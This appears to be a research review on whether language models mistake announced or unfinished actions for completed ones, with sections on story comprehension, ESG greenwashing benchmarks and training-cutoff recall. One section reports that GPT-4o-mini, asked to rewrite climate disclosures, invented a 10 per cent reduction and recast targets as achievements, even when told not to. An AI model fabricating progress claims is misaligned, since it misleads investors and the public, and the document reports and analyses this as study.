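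Pruś and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, asking each one 100 times at each of three randomness settings. Without an interruption, it answered "Yes" 94 per cent of the time for eating a strawberry and never for building a house. With an interruption, it rarely treated the action as finished, and its "Yes" answers fell below 5 per cent for 19 of the 20 accomplishments. The exception was reading a book, where "Yes" answers rose from 0 to 85 per cent when the text said that the reader had given up. GPT-4 had an easier task than the small models, because it could answer only "Yes" or "No", and "No" covered both "False" and "Unknown".

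Nobody appears to have published results on the imperfective paradox for the frontier models of 2026. Given GPT-4's answers and the improvement with model size, those models probably make far fewer of these mistakes, so the 94 to 100 per cent found in small models is a poor guide to how they would do.

### Unfinished actions in stories

Longer texts give a model more context, but they don't remove the problem. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 16 short stories that linguists had written for experiments with people. Each story has two versions. In one story, for example, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs, and seven models, including GPT-4o, judged a statement about where she ended up. The researchers repeated every question with 30 variations of the prompt.

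| Story | Statement | Answer counted as correct | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down | Lena is downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran down | Lena is not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running down | Lena is downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running down | Lena is not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The last two rows use a stricter standard than Ma and Miyao do. The story leaves open whether Lena reached the bottom, so "can't decide" is a good answer, but it is scored as wrong. This explains only a little of the gap between models and people, because the models chose something other than "True" or "False" in 9 per cent of their responses. They usually answered as if Lena had reached the bottom. Removing the rest of the story helped some models and hurt others, and overall accuracy on the unfinished actions stayed low.

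The same stories show that verb form has some effect on models' answers. In one, Rob either "washed" or "was washing" the dishes, Alisha arranges flowers in a vase, and later there is a loud noise. When de Langis and colleagues asked what had caused the noise, the models named the dishes more often if Rob "was washing" them. People's answers shifted in the same direction, and by more than most of the models' answers did.

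Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, tested six models on whether characters in five-sentence stories reach their goals. In one story, Sam can't sleep for fear of monsters until his father gives him a "magic" blanket. The models had to label an outcome as true, false or unsure, with the outcome worded once as completed ("Sam slept well") and once as in progress ("Sam was sleeping well"). The wording made little difference to the scores, which varied much more with the correct answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, F1 scores were between 0.75 and 0.82 for true outcomes and between 0.67 and 0.79 for false ones. For "unsure", which is the right answer when a text describes a plan but not what came of it, GPT-4o reached 0.46 and no other model exceeded 0.24.

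Vallurupalli and Ferraro also asked models whether the in-progress wording guarantees the completed one. Seeing the story raised GPT-4o's F1 score for "true" from 0.37 to 0.69 and lowered the small Llama model's from 0.48 to 0.23. These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers derived the correct answers from what happened in each story and describe no separate answers for models that never saw it. Their example also illustrates the paradox poorly, since sleeping is an activity and anyone who was sleeping has slept.

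### Why models assume completion

Ma and Miyao suggest that models expect goals to be achieved because people mostly write about goals that were. This is the reporting bias described by Gordon and Van Durme, applied to unfinished work. The explanation is plausible, but Ma and Miyao didn't examine any training text.

Language models turn each phrase into a long list of numbers. Ma and Miyao measured how similar the lists for "was building" and "built" are, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The typical similarity was about 0.75 for verbs of creation, such as "build", and about 0.78 for verbs of motion towards a goal, such as "cross", so the two forms were slightly more distinct for creation verbs. Yet the tested models made more mistakes with creation than with motion. When the work was interrupted, they got 18 per cent of the creation items right and 46 per cent of the motion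 items. Ma and Miyao conclude that models represent the difference between process and result but override it when they answer.

The evidence for this is weak. The numbers come from BERT, an older and much smaller Google model that was not among those tested, so they can't show what happened inside Llama or Qwen. The comparison uses four groups of verbs, the motion group has only eight verbs, and the correlation is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.07). Two different phrases would probably also get somewhat different numbers whether or not a model understood the difference between them. The story about the loud noise is better evidence that models register the verb form, because it comes from the tested models' own answers.

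An expectation of success does not explain GPT-4's answers well. If it did, GPT-4 should have inferred completion especially often for drawing a circle, which takes seconds and which people rarely abandon. It never inferred that the circle was complete, but 94 per cent of the time it inferred that a pint of beer was finished. It also tended not to infer completion for houses, snowmen and novels, the kind of creation on which the small models did worst.

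A simpler explanation, which Ma and Miyao also raise, is that small models may tend to accept any conclusion that repeats the words of the text. This would produce nearly the same results on uninterrupted sentences. But it can't fully explain the results, because interruptions cut most models' "True" answers by about half even though the repeated words were still there.

### From work in progress to plans

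These tests concern actions that had begun. An announcement may describe one that nobody has begun, which leaves more open:

| Sentence | Had work started? | Did the company finish the factory? |
|---|---|---|
| "The company plans to build a factory." | Unknown | Unknown |
| "The company was building a factory." | Yes | Unknown |
| "The company built a factory." | Yes | Yes |

*Temporal and Aspectual Entailment* (2019) makes the same distinction. The "was …ing" form describes an event under way, so a reader cannot infer the event's consequences from it. "Will" introduces an event that may not happen, and a reader may infer the outcome only if common sense suggests that such events are almost always completed.

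A model that treats a half-built factory as finished might still read a plan correctly, because "plans to" and "will" indicate the future more clearly than "was building" indicates unfinished work. Or it might make a larger error of the same kind and conclude from a press release that a factory the company has only announced is already built. None of the tests above compares the three sentences for the same project, so they don't show which is more likely.

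A test of hypothetical statements is closer to a test of plans. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) used invented peoples so that models could not answer from memory. In one text, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if they had belonged to a progressive society. The model is then asked what the Zogloxians fought for. The question can't be answered from the text, but ChatGPT answered "Women's rights".

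All the models did far worse on such texts than on plain statements, and they had particular difficulty with verbs like "might". On negated or hypothetical texts, 95 per cent of ChatGPT's errors came from answering as if the text had stated a fact. The question encourages this mistake because it presupposes that the Zogloxians fought for something. A user who pastes in the March press release and asks "When did the factory open?" is likewise assuming that it opened.

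## Tests on company reports that mix commitments with achievements

A company's sustainability report puts plans and results side by side, often on the same topic and in the same confident tone. One page may say that the company cut its water use last year and will halve its waste by 2030. Such reports therefore test the question more directly than stories do. An expert can usually tell from the wording whether the company presents an action as planned or done, without checking what happened.

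Companies also have a motive to make plans sound like achievements, because it makes them look greener. Such misleading claims are called greenwashing, and most of the tests below come from researchers who want to expose it. The researchers use "ESG" for the environmental, social and governance topics that the reports cover.

### The A3CG dataset

Ong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks*, built a dataset called A3CG from the sustainability reports of companies listed in Singapore. It contains 2,004 statements from 2017 to 2022. Five annotators, all doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in sustainability, marked the topics in each statement and labelled what the company was doing about each one. About a third of the statements contain no topic. The rest contain 2,723, each with one label:

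| Label | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 1,459 | The company has deployed wastewater filters |
| Planning | 379 | The company plans to increase waste recycling by 50 per cent in 2025 |
| Indeterminate | 885 | The company intends to improve workplace diversity "if feasible" |

The labels describe only how the text presents an action. Nobody checked whether the companies had deployed the filters or later increased their recycling.

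"Planning" and "implemented" roughly match the distinction between announcements and outcome reports, but "indeterminate" mixes the two. It covers hedged intentions like the one in the table, and also anything that doesn't clearly improve sustainability. The label therefore applies both to a company's report that it generated about 936,000 tonnes of sludge in 2019, which is something that happened, and to a company's statement that it will disclose its emissions from next year, which is a plan.

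Each topic can have only one label, so some plans go unlabelled. In one statement, a company says that by 2020 it had cut its carbon intensity by 44 per cent from 2007 levels, towards a target of 59 per cent by 2030. The label is "implemented", so the dataset doesn't test whether a model understands that the 59 per cent cut is still a target.

### What the scores measure

Ong and colleagues asked models to find every topic in a statement and label it. The main measure is an F1 score from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as correct only if both the topic and the label are right. The table shows results for some of the models on a test set covering all topics. CONTRASTE is a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on A3CG. The others are general language models that they prompted, some with a few worked examples. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the main score by the topic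 score to estimate how often a model that got the topic right also got the label right.

| Model | Topic and label | Topic only | Label right when topic right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRASTE | 71 | 78 | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 42 | 54 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3, no examples | 40 | 47 | 85% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 36 | 49 | 73% |
| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 20 | 34 | 60% |

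Most of the shortfall in Claude's main score of 42 comes from finding the topics, so the score does not measure how often Claude confused plans with deeds. Which words count as the topic is partly a matter of convention. For example, the guidelines prefer "workplace safety measures" to "safety measures", so a model can understand a statement perfectly and still mark the wrong words.

The last column is closer to the question, but it overstates performance because it also counts statements correctly marked as having no topic, which need no action label. One fine-tuned model scored 24 on the main measure without labelling any action correctly. Allowing for this, Claude's true figure could be as low as about 60 per cent, not far above the 54 per cent that a model would get by labelling every topic "implemented".

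Even a corrected figure would include every kind of wrong label, such as "indeterminate" for a plan or "planning" for a vague remark. The paper doesn't break errors down by label, so A3CG doesn't show how often models mistake plans for completed actions.

Ong and colleagues also report a separate score for labelling actions, and conclude from it that labelling actions is harder than finding topics. But the three scores are consistent only if the action score also penalises missed topics, in which case it would be lower even for a model that labelled actions well.

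Fine-tuning helped much less on topics left out of training, where CONTRASTE averaged 46 and Claude 42. The drop probably reflects difficulty recognising new topics more than difficulty distinguishing plans from achievements, because the fine-tuned models failed to mark even obvious topics such as "carbon emissions".

### Planned actions labelled as implemented

Ong and colleagues found that language models sometimes labelled planned actions as implemented. They call this error "future dependency", because the action depends on something that has not yet happened. In their example, a company says that its environmentally certified building projects will reduce carbon emissions by almost 95,000 tonnes a year once all of them "are fully completed". The correct label for "carbon emissions" is "planning", but the models mislabelled it.

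The words "fully completed" may have caused the models' error, much as "describing their protest" led the small network in Dai and colleagues' study to treat a protest as ongoing. But this example is a single sentence selected for a qualitative analysis. Ong and colleagues list future dependency among the language models' most prominent errors, but they do not count how often it occurred or compare it with the reverse error, labelling a completed action as planned.

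The other three prominent errors concern claims that should have been labelled "indeterminate". Models treated a general description of how companies can set up an environmental management system as something this company was doing. They also counted safety measures as an improvement even though the company had reduced or removed them. The third error is more debatable. One company wrote that "where possible" it had "implemented sustainable measures" to monitor its water use, and the annotators chose "indeterminate" because of the hedge. The answer "implemented" misses the hedge, but it does not confuse a plan with an action, since the sentence does say that the company acted.

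The fine-tuned models had trouble with grammar instead. None recognised a plan in a statement that a company "strives to" improve its resource efficiency and reduce consumption, apparently because "strives to" is some distance from "reduce". Ong and colleagues suggest prompting language models to reason about hedges, negation and future conditions before they answer, but didn't test this.

### Training on an ordered scale

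In a January 2026 follow-up, *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, Braun, Ong and colleagues try to build the difference between plans and completed actions into a model's internal representations. They treat the three labels as steps on a scale from indeterminate through planning to implemented. Before the usual fine-tuning on A3CG, they add a stage that adjusts the lists of numbers the model uses to represent each claim.

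This stage has two objectives. One moves claims closer together if they share both a topic and a label. The other is meant to teach the order of the labels. For each claim it uses a set of matching claims and a set of non-matching ones, and computes this penalty:

penalty = max(0, average distance to matches − average distance to non-matches + margin)

The penalty is zero when the matches are closer than the non-matches by at least the margin. Another mechanism adjusts the balance between the two objectives during training.

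The choice of matches is odd for this purpose. The paper defines the match for an implemented claim as a planned claim on the same topic, and vice versa. Every other claim is a non-match, even one with the same topic and label. So this objective pulls plans and achievements together, while the first one separates them. The paper describes the aim differently, as keeping claims about more concrete action closer than vaguer ones.

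The results are mixed. For T5, a small Google model, the average score on unfamiliar topics rose from 44.7 to 49.0. Most of that came from one of the three ways of dividing the topics, where the score rose by more than 10 points. It rose by about 3.5 points in another and fell slightly in the third. Braun and colleagues also tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and say that the method improved results on familiar topics without making unfamiliar ones worse. Their own table shows the average on unfamiliar topics falling for four of the five:

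| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.8 | 41.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 40.3 | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 31.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5 | 39.1 |

These scores again combine topic and label, so T5's gain could come entirely from finding more topics, with no improvement in telling plans from achievements.

### Promises and when to check them

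The largest shared test of corporate promises has a slightly misleading name. In "promise verification", a competition that Chen, Seki and colleagues (2025) describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 6*, nobody verifies whether a company kept its promise. Teams built systems to read extracts from ESG reports in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean and answer four questions:

- Does the extract contain a promise?
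- Does it give evidence that the company is acting on the promise?
- Is the link between promise and evidence clear, unclear or misleading?
- When could somebody check the promise: within two years, in two to five years, or later?

The question about timing is the most relevant here because the English, French and Japanese data include "already" as an additional answer. Of the 755 English extracts that contain a promise, 424 (56 per cent) have this label, as do 77 per cent of the Japanese extracts that contain one. The first question doesn't separate plans from deeds, because a "promise" in this dataset can be a principle or an existing programme as well as an announcement.

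Timing was also one of the hardest questions. A team that gave Llama 3.1 structured prompts and relevant background text got the best English score, 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score for spotting a promise was 0.82. Chen and colleagues think timing was difficult partly because it is more subjective and the annotators agreed less about it. The published scores also don't distinguish a system that answers "already" for a plan due next year from one that merely puts a 2029 target in the wrong range.

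The competition showed that some companies blur plans and results by announcing a future policy next to unrelated past figures, which gives the impression that they have started to act. This doesn't depend on verb tense, and every sentence may be accurate, so a model could label each one correctly and still miss the problem. The "misleading" label includes such cases, but only 43 examples across all five languages have that label, too few to measure how well a system detects them.

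*ESGPT* (Lee and Kim, November 2026) tested newer models on part of this test. It combined existing ESG datasets into a larger benchmark, whose "commitment analysis" category includes the English questions about promises and timing, along with three sets of questions about climate commitments and targets. GPT-4.1 answered 69 per cent correctly, GPT-5.1 68 per cent and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 66 per cent each. Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model from 2024, got 67 per cent. Lee and Kim's 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on ESG data that included A3CG, got 73 per cent.

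The category probably measures largely whether a model knows the annotators' conventions, which fine-tuning teaches and the short prompts hardly explain. This is a more plausible explanation of the results than that GPT-5.1 reads company reports no better than Llama-3.1-8B. One of Lee and Kim's examples supports it. An extract describes the safety training that a company gives its staff and the tests they must pass before working unsupervised. The annotators labelled it as containing a target, commitment or promise, while GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and both DeepSeek models labelled it as containing none. Lee and Kim count this as a failure to notice an implicit commitment. But the extract describes an existing practice and announces nothing, so the models' label is better for a reader who wants to separate plans from actions.

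In another example, all the compared models mistakenly labelled an extract as a climate commitment or action. The extract quotes a United Nations report on what the world would have to do to limit warming to 1.5°C, such as phasing out coal. The models seem to have reacted to the vocabulary of climate action regardless of whether the company was undertaking any. Lee and Kim don't report a separate score for the timing questions, which make up 400 of the 1,784 in the category, so the benchmark doesn't show whether newer models are better at recognising what a company has already done.

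### Rewriting plans as achievements

In the tests so far, models label text. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) instead asked a model to rewrite text, and it turned plans into achievements. The text came from European companies' 2022 answers to CDP, an organisation that collects voluntary climate disclosures, about their emissions targets and their progress towards them. The researchers picked 100 companies at random from those not on CDP's "A List" of leaders and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite their answers.

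The prompt included the company's goal of being on the A List, a request for an answer that highlighted "tangible actions and measurable progress", and an explicit instruction to greenwash. A second version added an instruction not to change planned actions into completed ones or targets into results. A third also required the model to keep to the original length.

One company had written, in rough English, that its target was to cut its use of refrigerant gas by 25 per cent. With no restrictions, GPT-4o-mini added that the company had already achieved a 10 per cent reduction, a figure it had made up. Chuang and colleagues say they often saw planned actions become achieved ones, but they don't report a rate.

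They then had a model rate the original and rewritten answers from 1 to 5. The model also compared each answer with a sample of others to estimate the percentage of comparisons it would win.

| Version | Average rating | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 48% |
| Greenwashed, no restrictions | 3.59 | 62% |
| Greenwashed, told not to turn plans into results | 3.52 | 59% |
| As above, at the original length | 3.20 | 51% |

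The rise from 2.96 to 3.59 does not measure how many plans were rewritten as achievements. Almost nine-tenths of the rise remained when the prompt prohibited that change, so better English, stronger wording and added detail may account for much of it. Extra length alone is an unlikely cause, since ratings mostly fell when the researchers repeated an answer twice. The model judge was given only the text, so it could not detect that the 10 per cent reduction was invented.

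It is unclear how well the prohibition worked because the paper contradicts itself. Chuang and colleagues first say that with the prohibition but no length limit, they saw only milder changes, such as new wording, environmental buzzwords and vague plans. They then say that several of these answers contained many fabricated claims, especially percentages and descriptions of actions. In an appendix they report false information in "many" of the answers, and in the conclusion they say that the model could turn plans into achievements when it ignored the instruction. Together, these statements indicate that some false claims got through, but there is no count of how many.

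Their refrigerant example shows how difficult the line is to draw. Under the prohibition, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies" to meet its target, though the original mentions no such work. The new sentence may seem to respect the instruction because it doesn't claim that the company has reached the target, but it reports work in progress where the original gave only a target.

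Such rewriting is weak evidence that the model can't tell a plan from a result. With no restrictions, GPT-4o-mini did what the prompt asked. A human copywriter following the same brief could invent the same 10 per cent while knowing it was false.

The answers written under the prohibition are more informative because the model had been told to present plans as plans. But the same prompt also included instructions to greenwash and to show measurable progress, which a company with only a target does not have. A false claim could come from these conflicting instructions, a general tendency to make up details, or a misreading of the original.

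A simple comparison could separate these explanations. The same model would rewrite the same answers for clarity only, with no request to greenwash, and then label each action in the original as planned or completed by the company. If it labelled the actions correctly and turned plans into results only when asked to greenwash, it was following the instruction. If it also turned plans into results in the neutral rewrite and labelled them wrongly, it probably misread them. Chuang and colleagues did not run either test.

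## What models recall about events near and after their training cutoff

All the tests above give the model a text to read or rewrite. A recall test provides no such text, and the model must also judge whether a date has passed. Whether a factory opening in June 2026 is still in the future depends on the current date, which the model has to infer from its training text or its prompt.

### The year implied by verb tense

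One way to find a model's implied present is to look at its verbs, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, did. Their prompt is the fragment "In [year] there". After "In 1960 there", the natural next word is "was" or "were", and after "In 2045 there" it is "will". They went through the years in order and looked for the first one in which the past tense was no longer the likelier choice:

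implied year = the earliest *y* for which *p*(was) + *p*(were) < *p*(is) + *p*(are) + *p*(will)

Each *p* is the probability the model gives to that verb after "In *y* there". The five verbs account for more than 90 per cent of the probability on average. The present tense is grouped with the future because it can describe scheduled events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

The researchers tried this on 13 base models, which have been through pretraining only. The implied year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. In whole years, the models have only two cutoffs, 2020 and 2023, so the test is narrower than the number of models suggests. The method still separated the two groups, giving 2019 or 2020 for the five models with a 2020 cutoff and years from 2021 to 2024 for the eight with a 2023 cutoff.

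Eight of the 13 models switched from the past tense to the present or future a year or two earlier than their training cutoffs would suggest, and only one switched later. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a cutoff of December 2023 but already prefers the present or future tense for 2022. A likely reason is that much of the text about any given year is written before that year ends, while histories and retrospectives keep appearing for decades. A corpus that ends in 2023 contains all the previews of 2022 but only the first year of retrospectives.

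Van Adrichem and colleagues used OLMo2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, to test whether the tense a model uses follows its training text. OLMo2 is pretrained first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller, better-quality selection. In a sample from each stage, they counted the verbs that came directly after "In [year] there" and those that shared a sentence with "in [year]". The table shows the year in which the past tense stopped being the most common.

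| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |

Both models switched tense at a later year when the text did, which is good evidence that they learn which tense to use from how people write about each year.

The tense also depends heavily on the digits themselves. The researchers replaced one component of OLMo2-7B's internal values at the year with the same component from a different prompt. If that prompt named a different year, the verb's tense tended to match that year. In some early layers (the first steps of the model's processing), the swap worked more than 90 per cent of the time even when the number came from a sum, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is". So a model that writes "In 2026 there will" may have no information about anything planned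 for 2026.

### Named events without a year

An appendix to the same study comes closer to testing announced plans by replacing the year in the prompt with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Van Adrichem and colleagues gave 29 such prompts, for events from 2010 to 2028, to four OLMo2 models (the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, before and after fine-tuning). A model that recalled when each event was due should switch to "will" for events after its cutoff of December 2023.

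None of the four did. The past tense dominated for every event, including those still to come, and the fine-tuned models preferred it more strongly than the base models. This looks like the error of treating a plan as done, but the evidence is thinner than 29 prompts suggest. Only seven of the events fall after the cutoff, and three of those are poor tests:

- "During the US presidential election campaign won by Trump, there" is meant to refer to 2024. The list contains exactly the same prompt for 2016, so the past tense is correct.
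- "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there" is meant to refer to 2028, but it also fits the Los Angeles Games of 1984.
- The prompt about the DeepSeek model release refers to a 2025 event that the company had not announced by the end of 2023.

That leaves four events that were public plans at the cutoff: the Paris Olympics opening ceremony on the Seine, the 2025 presidential inauguration, the 2026 World Cup and the 2026 Winter Olympics.

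The prompt's wording may also favour the past tense. People mostly write "During the …, there" about something that has happened, and "the" presupposes the event. A model could therefore write "was" because it usually follows this wording, whatever the model had learned about the date. The study doesn't control for this, but an easy way to do so would be to add the year and compare "During the 2018 Winter Olympics, there" with "During the 2026 Winter Olympics, there". If the tense stayed the same, the wording would be the likely cause. If it changed, the model could choose the right tense with this wording but had failed to recall the date when the year was missing. A change seems somewhat more likely, because the tense did shift with the year in other unusual fragments, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically".

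Small models may not have learned when the Milan Games were due. The appendix therefore shows that these four models don't reliably mark a named future event as future, but it doesn't show that they would say the event had happened if asked.

Another appendix contains 18 factual questions about recurring events and offices, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics, each worded in three ways. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4 per cent of the time. They gave a real but older answer 81 per cent of the time and an invalid one 15 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54 per cent of the time and gave invalid answers 5 per cent of the time.

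Three of these questions involve plans, because organisers choose the hosts of the World Cup and the Olympics years in advance. At the end of 2023, a model that confused an announced event with a completed one could have named Paris as the latest Summer Olympics host. The study has no separate label for this mistake, which presumably counts as an invalid answer. Even if every invalid answer were this mistake, the base models would still have given outdated answers five times as often. For recurring events, reports of earlier editions seem to influence the models more than announcements of the next one.

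### Telling a model the date

Developers often put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before a conversation, partly because chatbots may otherwise deny recent events. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the effect of this practice. They measured both the year implied by a model's verbs and the year it stated in response to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" Before fine-tuning, OLMo2-1B's stated years averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, it consistently said 2023.

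They then wrote "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt, for each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that they had fine-tuned with a line like this stated the right year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but its verbs switched tense at the right year in only 1.7 per cent. For example, when the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model said it was 1988 but still used the past tense for every year up to 2021.

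The difference comes from how the model learned each task. To state the year, it only has to copy a number from the prompt, which it practiced during fine-tuning. The tense it uses after "In 2026 there" depends on links between years and verbs learned from a vast number of sentences in pretraining, and one line in the prompt barely changes those links. Direct edits to the model's parameters support this explanation. An edit aimed at the verbs brought the implied year to within six years of each of the eight targets tried, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year had the opposite effect.

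Newer models vary a great deal. The table gives the percentage of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Stated year | Year implied by tense |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100 | 1.1 |
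| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100 | 53.3 |

Size doesn't explain the pattern, although the largest Qwen model did best on tense. The scoring is strict, since missing by one year counts as a failure. Most of the target years are decades or centuries from the present, while deployed models mainly need to handle the year or two after their cutoff. OLMo2-1B switched tense at 2029 when the prompt gave that year, but this may be partly luck, because it switched at 2024 when the prompt gave 2041.

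A model whose tense always followed the date in the prompt would also describe planned events as having happened without learning whether they did. If the prompt said it was December 2026, the model would change "In 2026 there will be a Winter Olympics" to "there was a Winter Olympics". It would be right about the Games, which took place in February, but wrong about any event that the organisers cancelled after the cutoff.

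### Effective cutoffs

What a model recalls may also be out of date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's "effective cutoff" for a source as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well several models predicted the text of each version. A model trained mainly on the 2021 versions should predict those best.

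The RedPajama models' training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the version the models matched best was from 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that more than 80 per cent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. New web crawls still pick up old copies of articles from other sites, and programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences. An older group of models closely matched their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia because the developers had deliberately included it three times. For versions of these models trained without the repeats, the best match was an earlier copy.

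A Wikipedia article about a scheduled event starts as an announcement, and editors turn it into a report of the outcome afterwards. If the training data contains five old copies from before the event and one from after, most of what the model learns from the article is in the future tense. Cheng and colleagues did not examine whether this leads models to recall the plan instead of the outcome.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this method missed the training cutoff by an average of 2.71 years, while their own method, which uses verb tense, missed it by 0.85. Verb tense is therefore the better guide to where the training data ends, but the 2.71 years are not simply an error, because the first method was designed to detect models that mostly learned old versions.

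### The last months before a cutoff

Events just before the cutoff have a similar problem. If a factory opens on 1 June and the training data ends on 15 June, the corpus can contain every announcement of the opening but only two weeks of reports that it happened.

It is hard to measure how thin this coverage is. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the age of pages in C4, a corpus from an April 2019 web crawl, by checking when the Internet Archive first recorded each address. It dated 92 per cent of the pages to between 2011 and 2019, and some pages to 10 to 20 years before the crawl. The Archive had no record of about a third of the addresses and sometimes recorded pages many months late, so the method is unsuitable for the final months before the crawl. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), most of the web corpora it examined store the date a page was collected instead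 of the date it was written.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the models themselves. It asks them 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, and scores each answer from 0 to 2. A program then searches for dates at which a model's average score drops.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Last drop in score | Questions refused after the drop |
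|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

For some models, reliable knowledge ends well before the stated cutoff. Their training data may contain too little about recent events, or fine-tuning may have taught them to decline questions about those events. The two explanations are hard to separate for Gemini. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably lacked the information, since it still attempted two-thirds of the questions but its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19.

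Claude Sonnet 4's score fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first step may mark the end of an initial round of training, followed by more selective updates. But in their results, at least 11 models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a round of training at the same time. Harder questions from that point on, or a change in the web text that all of them use, would better explain the shared drop.

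The benchmark can't show whether models confuse plans with outcomes, because Pęzik and colleagues removed questions about scheduled events. This rule is sensible for finding cutoffs, because a model can give the correct date of an event after learning only the plan. For example, the team rejected a question about the date of Queen Elizabeth II's state funeral, which a model could answer from an announcement made days earlier even if its training data didn't reach the funeral itself.

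A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and recommends treating only the release date as a firm limit. Models can misreport their own cutoffs too. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI gives. A model that compares an event's date with its cutoff to judge whether it could know the outcome may therefore use the wrong cutoff.

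Most models are also bad at dating events they did learn about. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024) put different dates in front of more than 8,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and checked which date made each headline most probable. Models with 1 to 72 billion parameters picked the right year for 22 to 55 per cent of the headlines, compared with about 14 per cent for random guessing among the seven years. None picked the exact day for much more than 2 per cent. Instruction tuning usually made the results worse, and it lowered the best model's accuracy on the year from 55 to 44 per cent. Models this imprecise would often fail to tell a planned date from an actual one a few weeks later, even if both were in the training data.

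### Cancelled and postponed events

The most direct way to test recall would be to ask models about events that organisers announced and then cancelled, postponed or renamed. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although 2020 offers many examples. Wimbledon and the Eurovision Song Contest were cancelled that year, and the Tokyo Olympics were postponed to 2021. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) reproduces one text that gives 24 March 2020 as the date the postponement was announced, and another that states the Games kept the name "Tokyo 2020" despite the delay.

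The closest thing to such a test is a single example in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper addresses a different problem, which is how to train models to answer from the standpoint of an earlier date without using later knowledge. The example is an answer to a prompt for five facts about the 2020 Summer Olympics as of 1 January 2020. The answer includes the correct statement that the opening ceremony "was planned for July 24, 2020", but also the false statement that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020". The relay was planned for that date, but the organisers postponed the Games two days before, and it began in March 2021.

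The answer therefore describes the relay's planned start on 26 March as if it had happened, but the relay did not start that day. GPT-5.4, which wrote critiques of such answers for use as training data, objected only that the relay was still in the future on 1 January. It didn't mention that the relay failed to start as planned, even though it corrected an unrelated error about the Olympic Village in the same answer. Its instructions did include a useful rule that a claim may say a future event was scheduled or announced, but not that it had opened, concluded or otherwise happened. One example can't show how often models make this mistake, and the request to write as if it were January 2020 may have contributed to it.

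The study mainly reports how often models' answers include knowledge from after the date set in the prompt. When that date was one day before an event, GPT-5.4 still gave the event's actual date in 50 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 48 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 per cent. When it was 30 days before, the figures were 7, 5 and 41 per cent. Telling a model to "assume today is" a certain date was less effective at preventing this than telling it to use only information from before that date, which fits the finding that stating the year leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged.

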